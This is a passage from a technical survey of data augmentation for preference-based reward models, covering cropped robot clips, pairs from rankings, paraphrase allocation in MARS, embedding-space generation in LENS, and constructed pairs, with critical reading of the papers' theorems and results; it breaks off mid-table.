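The pieces need to be the same length because the reward model scores a clip by adding up the rewards at each step. If every step had a reward of 0.5, a 55-step piece would score 27.5 and a 45-step piece 22.5, a difference of 5 due only to length.

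One comparison can yield 1,441 pairs of pieces, but any two pieces of the same clip share at least 30 steps, so the effective number of comparisons grows by far less than that.

Cropping can also remove the moment that decided the judgement. A person can judge walking from almost any part of a clip, but a robot arm may not open a window until the end. If it opens in the last five of 60 steps, about half of all cropped pieces miss it, and the clip labelled as better then shows the arm only reaching for the handle.

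### Adding clips that nobody has judged

The second part of SURF uses pseudo-labels, which are predicted labels used in training as if a person had given them. The reward model predicts which of two unjudged clips is better, and the pair is used for training only if the model is more than 99% confident (99.9% in three of the tasks). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these thresholds correspond to differences of 4.6 and 6.9 between the clips' total predicted rewards. Clips reach such differences easily because they have many steps. Over 50 steps, an average difference of 0.092 per step adds up to 4.6.

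Unlabelled clips take no extra work to collect, because the robot produces them while it practises. SURF used four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one in each training batch, and cropped both kinds. A confidence threshold of 95% gave worse results than higher thresholds. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled one also gave slightly worse results than using four, possibly because the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data.

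The researchers added both parts of SURF to PEBBLE, an existing method for training robots from preferences, and compared the result with plain PEBBLE on nine simulated tasks. A robot arm handles objects in six of the tasks, and a simulated body walks or runs in the other three. The number of labels ranged from 100 for a two-legged walking task to 10,000 for a hammering task. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all nine tasks. On the window-opening task, SURF matched a robot trained directly on the true reward with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500.

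To separate the two parts, the researchers trained the walker with 100 labels and added one part at a time. Cropping improved the results with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination worked best. They found the same pattern on the window and hammer tasks, so the loss of decisive moments doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit there. In further tests on the walker:

- SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels and smaller with 200 or 400.
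- Multiplying all observations in a clip by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping.
- Adding random noise to the observations made the results worse.
- Combining cropping with either of these gave no further improvement.

A program labelled every pair of clips by adding up the task's true reward, which makes the experiments quick and repeatable but leaves out human mistakes and differences in taste. The results therefore show that cropping helps when labels are exact, but not how often a person would still prefer the same clip after cropping.

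### Twenty crops from each comparison

SURF makes one new crop each time it uses a comparison in training. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes 20 at once, each 35 to 45 steps long, from 50-step clips. SURF also produces many versions of a comparison over a whole training run, so the difference is smaller than it sounds, but with 20 crops each update averages over more of them.

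Their method, QPA, makes two changes besides cropping. It collects judgements only on the robot's recent behaviour, so labels aren't wasted on things the robot no longer does, and it trains the policy more often on recent experience. When the researchers added the three changes one at a time, cropping helped on most tasks but not all.

They also ran SURF and PEBBLE themselves, again with a program as the judge. The first three rows show the total reward and the others the success rate:

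| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Running (cheetah) | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Walking on four legs | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% |

SURF did worse than the method it extends in five of these six rows, including all three tasks with a robot arm. Cropping could explain this if it often removed the decisive moment, but QPA also crops and did best in every row, so the problem may instead be SURF's pseudo-labels. It could also be chance, because success rates on the arm tasks varied by about 40 percentage points between the five runs. The results still make SURF's uniform success in its own paper look less certain. Hu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better,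 but they used SURF's published code and settings.

A more recent method, *PRIMT* (2025), changes what happens in the clip. A language model takes a preferred clip and makes a small edit that should make it worse, such as adding a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. The original and edited clips form a new pair, with the original labelled as better. Because everything else stays the same, the reward model can learn that the hesitation itself is bad. But this label comes from the edit rather than from a person, so its accuracy depends on whether people mind the hesitation.

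### Pairs from a ranking

An annotator who ranks four responses from A (best) to D (worst) supplies six comparisons: A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D. In general, each of K responses forms a pair with K − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so a ranking gives

K(K − 1)/2

pairs. An annotator who judged the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine separately would have to read 72 responses instead of nine.

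Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't alter the text, so the pairs are as natural as any others. The method assumes only that the annotator's preferences are consistent, so someone who puts A above B and B above C would also choose A over C. However, a single ranking mistake can mislabel several pairs. In a ranking of nine, swapping two neighbours gives one wrong label, but putting the worst response first gives eight. The pairs also overlap heavily, which made InstructGPT's reward model overfit early.

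When people or programs only sort responses into good and bad, each good response can still be paired with each bad one, so three good responses and five bad ones make 15 pairs. *SemOPT* (2026) uses such pairs to train a reward model for programs that solve planning problems. It pairs correct programs with several incorrect ones, which run without errors but solve the wrong problem. According to the paper, training on pairs makes the model less prone to fit surface patterns than training it to label single programs as right or wrong.

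Expansion can also unbalance a dataset. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) paired each poor tutoring response with every better one, which produced 52,540 pairs, far more than any other kind of comparison. Training on all of them would mostly have taught the reward model to recognize poor responses. The researchers therefore kept a random 854, the size of the next largest group, in a final training set of 11,346 pairs.

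Developers can check for inconsistent pairs if they have a second judgement. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which trains reward models for questions about images, uses a model to score responses both as a whole list and in pairs. It keeps a pair only if both sets of scores favour the same response. The same check would work for a human ranking if annotators also judged some of its pairs directly.

### Paraphrase and back-translation

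Unlike a ranking, which has to be planned before the annotators start work, rewording can be applied to comparisons that already exist. A developer can ask a language model to paraphrase a response, or use back-translation, which translates the response into another language and then back. "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" might come back from French as "Consult a doctor if the fever persists for over three days".

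Both methods aim to keep the meaning. This usually keeps the preference too, but not always:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg to get a hard yolk? | "About ten minutes in boiling water." | "About three minutes in boiling water." |
| Same prompt, responses paraphrased | "Boil it for roughly ten minutes." | "Boil it for roughly three minutes." |
| Write a bakery slogan of exactly five words. | "Fresh bread, baked every morning." | "We bake all our bread fresh every single day." |
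| Same prompt, responses paraphrased | "Every morning we bake new loaves." | "Our loaves are fresh daily." |

The paraphrases preserve the factual difference between the egg answers but not the difference in length between the slogans. The chosen slogan now has six words and the rejected one has five, so the original label favours the slogan that breaks the instruction. Checking each slogan's meaning wouldn't reveal the error.

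Good paraphrasing models rarely change the meaning of a response. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 responses with as few of the original words as possible. The researchers read 40 of the reworded responses and found that 39 kept the meaning. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country, which is hard to reword. A second model flagged nine of the 400 (2.25%) as possibly wrong.

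Each pair contains two responses, so up to 4.5% of pairs could have a flagged one. By the rough calculation in the previous section, wrong labels on about 5% of the copies are enough to cancel their benefit if the copies closely resemble the originals. A changed meaning won't always reverse the preference, which lowers the rate of wrong labels, but cases like the slogans raise it.

Rewording produces many pairs from few paraphrases. With n⁺ paraphrases of the chosen response and n⁻ of the rejected one, every version of the first can be paired with every version of the second, which gives

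(n⁺ + 1)(n⁻ + 1) − 1

new pairs. Three paraphrases of each response give 15. Using all combinations also keeps the style balanced. If a developer paraphrased only the chosen responses, a reward model could learn to give high scores to the paraphrasing program's style.

*reWordBench* (2025) uses paraphrases without copying the label. It trains a reward model on responses that each have a target score s, and minimizes

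(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is a paraphrase of the response y, and α sets how much the second term matters. If a response scores 2.0 and its paraphrase 1.2, the second term is 0.64α, and training pulls the two scores together. The resulting reward models also became more robust to other changes that they hadn't seen in training. Paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in preliminary tests.

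This method assumes only that the two wordings deserve the same score. It involves no judgment about which of two responses is better, so it doesn't repeat an annotator's mistake in every copy.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) found that adding rewrites in varied styles to a set of 20,000 examples helped more than expanding the set to 80,000. This fits the argument that augmentation teaches a model to ignore style, which more examples of the same kind may not do.

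### MARS: more paraphrases for close pairs

With a fixed budget for paraphrases, a developer has to decide which comparisons to reword. The simplest choice is uniform augmentation, which gives every comparison the same number. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, give more to the pairs that the reward model finds hardest to separate. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the margin Δ of every comparison with the current reward model.
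2. Divide the budget so that pairs with margins near zero get the most paraphrases.
3. Paraphrase the chosen and rejected responses, and add all the new combinations to the dataset with the original labels.
4. Train the reward model on the larger dataset, then start again with the new margins.

The second step uses a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. For a budget of B paraphrases, comparison i gets

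B × e^(−|Δᵢ|/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−|Δⱼ|/τ)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The temperature τ, which is unrelated to the τ in DPO, sets how strongly the method favours close pairs. For three comparisons, a budget of 100 and τ = 1, the result is:

| Margin | e^(−margin) | Paraphrases | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 68 | 1,224 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 28 | 224 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 4 | 8 |

The last column assumes an even split between chosen and rejected responses. Combining the paraphrases makes the allocation much more lopsided, so the closest comparison gets 68% of the paraphrases but 84% of the new pairs. A τ of 5 would spread the paraphrases more evenly, at 42, 35 and 23.

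The formula does not depend on the sign of the margin. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly with a margin of −3 gets as few paraphrases as one it ranks correctly with a margin of 3, although its loss is about 60 times as large. MARS therefore produces more paraphrases of pairs the model is uncertain about, and few of pairs it confidently ranks incorrectly.

Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for the reward model's mistakes more directly. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to guide the writing of new responses towards ones it scores wrongly, such as a good response with a low score. Each new response is supposed to stay in the same class as the original, good or bad, so it can keep the original's label.

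### The curvature argument

Bhattacharjee and colleagues justify their choice with the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the model's weights change. The more sharply it bends around its minimum, the more precisely the data determine the weights, because fewer settings of the weights fit the data almost equally well.

They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features. Let ψ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and let p be the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The curvature that one comparison contributes is then

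p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

where ψψᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries in ψ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.249 at a margin of 0.1, 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3. With similar features, the closest pair therefore contributes more than five times as much curvature as the clearest. The same factor appeared in the standard error of a margin.

The theorem in *MARS* compares the original data with a mixture of original and augmented pairs. Let a be the share of original pairs. If all original margins are at least m₁ and all augmented ones at most m₂, which is smaller, the mixture has at least

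a + (1 − a) × β × c(m₂)/c(m₁)

times the average curvature of the original data, in every direction. Here c(m) is p(1 − p) at margin m, and β measures how well the augmented pairs cover the features of the original ones. With half the data augmented, β = 1, m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If β is only 0.2, it is 0.94, and the theorem no longer guarantees an increase.

The assumption about margins conflicts with the method, which selects close pairs from the original data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and describe close pairs as outliers in the main dataset. But close pairs may be common in HH-RLHF, since the ten reward models in an earlier experiment gave about 40% of its pairs a negative or near-zero preference strength.

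More seriously, higher curvature doesn't always mean more information about people's preferences. Adding exact duplicates of close pairs would generally raise the average curvature too, although a duplicate contains nothing new. The usual link between curvature and precision relies on each label being a separate observation, but 1,224 pairs made from one comparison all depend on one person's choice.

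The researchers also measured curvature on 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which they sorted into five groups by margin. Pairs with smaller margins had higher curvature, including in the direction where the loss was flattest. The general pattern follows from the formula for p(1 − p). The result in the flattest direction is more informative because it also depends on the features.

### Results against other methods

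Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared MARS with no augmentation, uniform augmentation and West-of-N, which builds pairs from the responses a reward model ranks best and worst. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and MARS had the highest accuracy on all three. On PKU-SafeRLHF it reached 66%, compared with 60% to 62% for the alternatives. The average margin divided by its standard deviation was 0.30 instead of 0.24, so the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped somewhat less.

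They then used the reward models to train two small language models with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often another model preferred the answers from the policy trained with MARS:

| Policy and dataset | Against uniform augmentation | Against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, HH-RLHF | 51% | 52% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 58% | 54% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, UltraFeedback | 51% | 55% |
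| Llama 3.2 1B, HH-RLHF | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, UltraFeedback | 52% | 54% |

MARS won every comparison, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage. But most of its wins over uniform augmentation are small. Its average win rate is about 53% against uniform augmentation and 55% against West-of-N, and a 51% win rate would need about 10,000 test comparisons to be two standard errors above 50%. Choosing which pairs to paraphrase therefore seems to matter a little in these tests.

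All the models, including the paraphraser, were small by current standards. The reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base, had fewer than 200 million parameters, the policies had about 1 billion, and the judge had 3 billion. A large reward model may already give different wordings of an answer similar scores, in which case paraphrases would help it less. A better paraphraser could make the paraphrases more useful by making fewer errors.

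The revised version of *MARS* (2026) also considers the difference in meaning between the chosen and rejected responses, to increase the contrast between them. It covers several reward models, adds two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and AlpacaEval, and reports improvements over existing methods. It concludes that augmentation works best when both the margin and the meaning guide it.

### Are close pairs worth copying?

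Human labels are often least reliable on close pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model's margins are right, a single annotator picks the less popular response 48% of the time at a margin of 0.1, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. In the example with 100 paraphrases, about 40 would then have a label that most people disagree with, compared with 26 under uniform augmentation. Among the new pairs, the share rises to 44%.

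Iterative data smoothing instead weakens the labels of such pairs. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang also regard small margins as a frequent sign of noisy data and filter out ambiguous pairs. By contrast, *APLOT* (2025) puts more emphasis on hard pairs to keep a reward model from overfitting the easy ones.

Both views can be right, because a margin near zero has two possible causes. People may be divided, as they might be over two poems, or they would agree but the reward model hasn't learned the difference. The reward model that could barely separate "superposition" from "entanglement" is an example of the second cause, because that question had a clear answer. More examples of that distinction would be useful, provided that the paraphraser didn't confuse the two words. Extra copies of one person's choice between the poems would mostly make the model overconfident.

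The margin alone can't distinguish these cases, and it also depends on how one measures it. Huang, Wu and colleagues found in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that margins from a reward model and margins from the language model being trained often give contradictory assessments of the same data.

The main experiments in *MARS* don't settle the matter, because they don't vary the share of wrong labels or check whether the pairs with the most paraphrases had reliable labels. If noise were the main problem, one might expect the smallest gains on HH-RLHF, whose labels are known to be poor. MARS beat uniform augmentation by only 51% and 52% there, but the results on UltraFeedback were the same. The accuracy gains suggest that the extra copies did more good than harm overall, at least for this reward model.

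Leaving out close pairs may not matter much either. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes training runs that kept only pairs whose quality scores differed by at least a threshold, which varied from one to five points across runs. The strictest filter left 1,815 pairs and the loosest 148,764, yet win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the highest at a threshold of three. This is only weak evidence about the closest pairs, because the amount of training and the mix of responses changed along with the filter, and no run used all pairs.

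A developer with several judgements per pair, such as the three in HelpSteer3-Preference, could test the objection. The developer would train one reward model on extra paraphrases of close pairs on which the annotators agreed, and another on the same number of paraphrases of close pairs on which the annotators disagreed. If only the first model got better at predicting held-out human labels, the developer should use agreement as well as the margin to decide which pairs to paraphrase.

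## Can new examples be generated in embedding space instead of text?

Paraphrasing takes computing time because one model has to generate the new response and another has to process it before scoring it. Researchers can avoid both steps by changing an existing response's embedding, the list of numbers a model computes from it, instead of its text.

### What an embedding is

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model. A reward model built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B calculates its score from a 4,096-number embedding of the prompt and response. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a slightly altered embedding can represent a slightly different response, although the wording of that response is unknown.

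A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 400 passes to write an answer of 400 tokens (words or parts of words), while a network of about half a million parameters can produce a new embedding in one pass. The idea of generating examples in embedding space is older than language model alignment. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) describes how researchers first trained models on blends of two examples and later blended the embeddings instead.

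The language model has to stay frozen because further training would change every embedding, so the developer trains only a small network that converts embeddings into scores. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training and evaluating such a network with 10,000 training samples took 28 seconds on ordinary processors, while partly retraining a 2-billion-parameter model took 79 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

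The small network did as well as the retrained model or better when labels were few or unreliable. It also did about as well on comparisons about harmlessness, but on helpfulness the retrained model did better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy on HH-RLHF for a weighted sum of embedding features, compared with 62% for a fully retrained GPT-2, which is a weak baseline because it dates from 2019.

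### How LENS makes new pairs

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, introduced a method called LENS that generates preference pairs as embeddings:

1. Run each prompt through the frozen language model, once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one, and save both embeddings.
2. Train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on them. Its encoder compresses the 4,096 numbers into a code of 16, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from the code.
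3. Make several noisy versions of each code by adding random numbers from a normal distribution.
4. Keep the versions that are most likely under the distribution the VAE has learned.
5. Decode them into new embeddings and form pairs, with the versions of chosen responses labelled as better.
6. Train a small reward model on the original and new pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

A VAE's encoder gives a mean and a spread for each of the 16 numbers instead of one fixed value. During training, the decoder therefore has to rebuild the embedding from slightly different codes, which prepares it for the noise in step 3. The VAE's loss is

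reconstruction error + β × KL divergence − γ × W₂

The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that codes between the known ones also decode to something plausible. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the code distributions of the chosen and the rejected response, and subtracting it rewards the VAE for moving the two apart. With means μ and spreads σ, the distance is

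W₂ = √(|μ⁺ − μ⁻|² + |σ⁺ − σ⁻|²)

The encoder uses different final layers for chosen and rejected responses, so it needs the human label to encode a response.

### Within a prompt or across prompts?

Tao and colleagues probably paired responses only within each comparison, although their formula for step 5 combines every chosen embedding with every rejected one, whether or not they share a prompt. They describe the augmented dataset as k times the size of the original, with k up to 8, and their first theorem is based on the assumption that each new pair comes from a single comparison. If the formula were applied literally, 1,000 comparisons with one noisy version of each response would give 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, pairs.

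Pairing across prompts would produce many false labels. In the earlier examples, "That's a tough one" is a chosen response and "Paris." is a rejected response to a different prompt. Pairing them would label "That's a tough one" as the better response, even though only "Paris." answers its question. *RRM* (2024), a text method that borrows responses from other prompts, handles this by keeping the prompt in each new record and labeling the pair a tie if neither response belongs to that prompt.

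### Does the preference survive the noise?

The first theorem limits how far the margin can fall. Let r* be the best reward function that the small network could learn, e⁺ and e⁻ the original embeddings, and ê⁺ and ê⁻ the new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L(Gt + ε)^α

t = σ√(m + 2√(m ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ))

Here m is the length of the code, σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, and t limits the noise's total size. G is the most the decoder can magnify the noise, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. L and α (where α ≤ 1) limit how quickly the reward can change between nearby embeddings. In words, the order stays the same if the original margin is larger than the combined effect of noise and reconstruction error.

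With m = 16, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.64. Tao and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.83, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.91. They didn't measure L, G or α. If all three were 1, the margin could fall by 2 × (0.64 + 0.91) = 3.1, more than the average original margin of 2.86, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for a typical pair. This calculation also uses the average reconstruction error, although the theorem strictly requires the largest.

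The researchers got a better result when they checked the new pairs directly, using a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons in place of r*. The average margin was 2.64, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their original order. By the earlier rough calculation, errors in the other 6.1% would cancel the benefit of near-identical copies but not that of more varied ones.

### A reversed inequality

The second theorem concerns the reward model's estimation error, which is its expected loss minus that of r*. For N comparisons and embeddings of d numbers, the proof uses these upper bounds:

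original data: C√((d + log(1/δ))/N)

augmented data: C√((d + log(1/δ))/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) × B/N^p

More augmentation shrinks the first term of the second bound, as if every copy were an independent comparison. The other term is the bias from imperfect copies, and p measures how fast the VAE's reconstruction error falls as N grows. For very large k, dividing the augmented bound by the original one gives

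A × N^(1/2 − p), where A = B / (C√(d + log(1/δ)))

Augmentation can lower the bound only if this ratio is below 1. What that requires of N depends on p:

- If p is above 1/2, N has to be larger than A^(1/(p − 1/2)).
- If p is exactly 1/2, N makes no difference and A has to be below 1.
- If p is below 1/2, N has to be smaller than (1/A)^(1/(1/2 − p)).

The paper requires N to be larger than (1/A)^(1/(1/2 − p)) in every case. That is correct for p above 1/2, where the exponent is negative, but backwards for p below 1/2. Tao and colleagues estimated p at 0.26 and the threshold at about 66 comparisons. They conclude that 66 are enough for augmentation to help. With their own constants, the bound actually favours augmentation only when there are fewer:

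| Original comparisons | Augmented bound ÷ original bound, for very large k |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 66 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 50,000 | 4.9 |

The proof also assumes that the distance between old and new embeddings shrinks as N grows, although the noise stays the same size. LENS may still work with 1,000 comparisons, since a higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher error, but the evidence for it comes from its experiments rather than the proof.

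### Results with 1,000 comparisons

Tao and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and another 1,000 from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on each set with different kinds of augmentation. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 responses to new prompts, and a gold reward model from the Skywork family scored the picks. The table shows the average gold scores, with the size of the augmented dataset relative to the original:

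| Method | HH-RLHF, original | 2× | 8× | TL;DR, original | 2× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model retrained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| New text, small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
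| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.48 |

LENS had the highest score at every level of augmentation. Its 8× result on HH-RLHF varied by about 0.12 across three runs, less than half its lead over the best text method. The second row is the closest comparison because it uses the same kind of reward model and differs only in the added data.

For the text methods in the table, Llama wrote several new responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons chose the best and worst as a pair. These methods benefited indirectly from far more human labels than LENS did, which makes LENS's lead more impressive. But they aren't paraphrasing methods like MARS, so the experiment doesn't show whether LENS beats paraphrases of the same 1,000 comparisons.

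Training on embeddings drawn from a normal distribution made the reward model worse, and adding more of them made it worse still. This is probably because the draws don't belong to any particular comparison, so a "chosen" and a "rejected" embedding may resemble answers to unrelated prompts. Adding noise to the 4,096 numbers in an existing embedding keeps the link to a comparison but had little effect. Most random changes in so many dimensions probably don't correspond to differences between real responses.

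LENS also beat text augmentation with all six language models tested, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters. It improved on the original data at every dataset size from 100 to 50,000 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, fourfold augmentation raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93.

For the 8× dataset from HH-RLHF, generation took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6 on a single GPU, and the whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. The saving is small compared with the $24,000 estimated earlier for 1,000 human comparisons, but it matters when repeating the process on a large dataset. The paper also calls the generator 16,000 times smaller, but that comparison excludes the 8-billion-parameter model that LENS still needs for the embeddings.

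### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers varied which parts of the VAE chosen and rejected responses share, using HH-RLHF and fourfold augmentation:

| Version | Gold score |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.43 |
| Separate encoders and decoders | 1.35 |
| Everything shared | 1.47 |
| Everything shared except the encoder's final layers | 1.96 |

Nearly all of the improvement disappears when the encoder treats chosen and rejected responses alike. One explanation is that the separate layers mark each code as "chosen" or "rejected", and the decoder turns this mark into the average difference between chosen and rejected embeddings. Each new pair would then contain information from all 1,000 comparisons. This could keep the reward model from fitting quirks of individual examples, but it would also strengthen any bias that many labels share, such as a preference for longer responses.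 Comparing LENS with a reward model that scores responses only by that average difference would test this explanation.

The gold score also varied with the amount of noise. It was 1.63 with a variance of 0.001, 1.96 with 0.01 and 1.51 with 1.0. A variance of 1.0 equals that of the standard normal distribution the codes are meant to follow, so it should blur most of the differences between individual responses. The score was still above 1.43, which fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from a general difference between chosen and rejected responses.

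Other settings can also undo the improvement. The score was 1.96 with β at 1, the best value, but fell to 1.48 at 0.1 and 1.23 at 5. A γ of 0.1 worked best, and the researchers suspect that higher values made the new pairs too easy. A developer with only 1,000 comparisons would have to set some aside to choose these values.

Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to settle two details. The paper gives the noise a variance of 0.01 in one place and a standard deviation of 0.01 in another, which would make the noise ten times smaller. The example command in the code's instructions, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, selects 50,000 samples but trains the reward model on 1,000. If the VAE used all 50,000, it would learn from many more human labels than the reward model. The example may not match the paper's experiments,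 since the paper describes only 1,000 seed comparisons, but a replication should restrict both networks to the same 1,000.

### What the gold scores leave open

No people judged the selected responses, and a higher gold score doesn't always mean a good answer. For example, one prompt asked for a summary of a post about whether a housing rule in Portland is a law or a guideline. The reward model trained with LENS picked a rambling summary that ends with the stray words "Stuff to do". The gold model still scored this summary higher than the other reward model's choice, at −0.8 compared with −2.3.

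LENS also did better when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers used two reward models, one trained with text augmentation and one with LENS, to select responses for further training of a language model. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the LENS selections in 61% of comparisons. This makes it less likely that LENS's advantage comes only from the gold model's biases, though GPT-4 may share some of them. Accuracy on held-out human choices, which both datasets contain, would be a more direct test. Choosing among 16 responses is mild optimization, so the results don't show whether LENS prevents overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

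Tao and colleagues note that LENS, which uses a frozen embedding, doesn't adapt when the language model or the data change during training. DPO needs the probability of an actual text, so it can't use the new pairs, which are only embeddings. People also can't read the pairs to check their labels.

### Related methods in 2026

No independent replication of LENS seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) also generates data in a model's internal space, but for recognizing emotions in languages with little training data.

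Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use the model's internal space only to decide what text to generate. They use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many features that people can often interpret, to find relevant features that occur in a large reference collection but not in the training data. A language model then writes examples with those features, and the researchers keep the examples that activate the features strongly enough. Average accuracy in reward modelling rose from 62.9% to 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for the best alternative generation method. This approach is slower than LENS, but it produces text that people can inspect and any training method can use.

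A test outside preference learning suggests that staying close to real data matters more than variety. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared augmentation methods on seven text classification datasets, most with some rare categories. One method blends the embeddings of two texts from the same category, then adds the real training text closest to the blend. None of the methods that used a large language model to write new text did significantly better than this one, and they fell further behind as the categories became more unequal in size. But the blending method only repeats existing texts, which helps by making rare categories more common. Repeating a preference comparison adds nothing new, so the result doesn't show that a reward model benefits from generated embeddings.

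## Can pairs be built so that the better answer is known in advance?

A developer who deliberately makes a response worse knows which version is better without asking anyone. The robot clip and its copy with an added hesitation were one such pair. For text, the simplest pairs come from tasks where a rule or a program can confirm which response is better.

### Constraints and bugs

Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for another short goldfish poem, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The developer sends a model this prompt, then sends it again without the rule about the letter. The first poem opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and keeps to g throughout, so it becomes the chosen response. The second opens with "In circles bright", which breaks the rule, so it becomes the rejected one.

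The stored prompt has to include the rule. Otherwise, a reward model would learn that goldfish poems are better when their sentences start with g. Lambert also considers the rejected poem worse as a poem, so a reward model could fit the label without checking how the sentences start. A developer could prevent this by storing the same two poems again with the label reversed, under a prompt that forbids sentences starting with g, so that only the rules in the prompts explain both labels.

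For mathematics problems, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For code, a developer can take a working program and insert a bug. For example, replacing "max" with "min" breaks a function that should return the largest number in a list. But some changes have no effect. In a loop that keeps the largest number so far, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" gives the same result. The developer should therefore run both versions on test cases before labelling them.

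### Traces of the edit

A model that inserts a bug into code may also add a comment explaining it. A reward model trained on pairs of original and buggy code could then learn to detect the comment instead of the bug. Chen and colleagues trained partly on a public set of code pairs whose makers had removed error comments and similar traces to prevent this.

*reWordBench* describes a telltale formatting difference in RewardBench, a widely used test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses in ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In all its mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had relied on the format for some of its correct choices.

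Removing known traces doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended difference. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model that explains its choice before making it, and compared its explanations with reference lists of the differences that mattered. When they rewarded it only for picking the right response, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but the share of correct choices with the wrong reasons also rose, from 11.5% to 21.6%. When they also rewarded reasons that matched the lists, that share fell to 5.1%. A language model wrote the reference lists, so these figures are approximate, but they show that accuracy can improve while the reasoning gets worse.

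### Choosing the label first

Most requests have no rule or test case that separates good answers from bad ones. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RMBoost*, therefore rely on a language model's ability to follow instructions:

1. The model writes a response to a prompt.
2. The developer decides whether the second response should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites the first response accordingly, guided by a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness.
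4. Optionally, a model checks the pair and discards it if the quality is low.

In one example, the first response summarizes a post about parents who had already called a breakdown service when a police officer made them use an expensive tow truck. The second leaves out the breakdown service, so the officer's behaviour seems less strange.

Shen and colleagues trained four small reward models on existing comparisons, on their new pairs, and on both together. The table shows the accuracy of two of them on held-out comparisons:

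| Reward model and task | Existing | New | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
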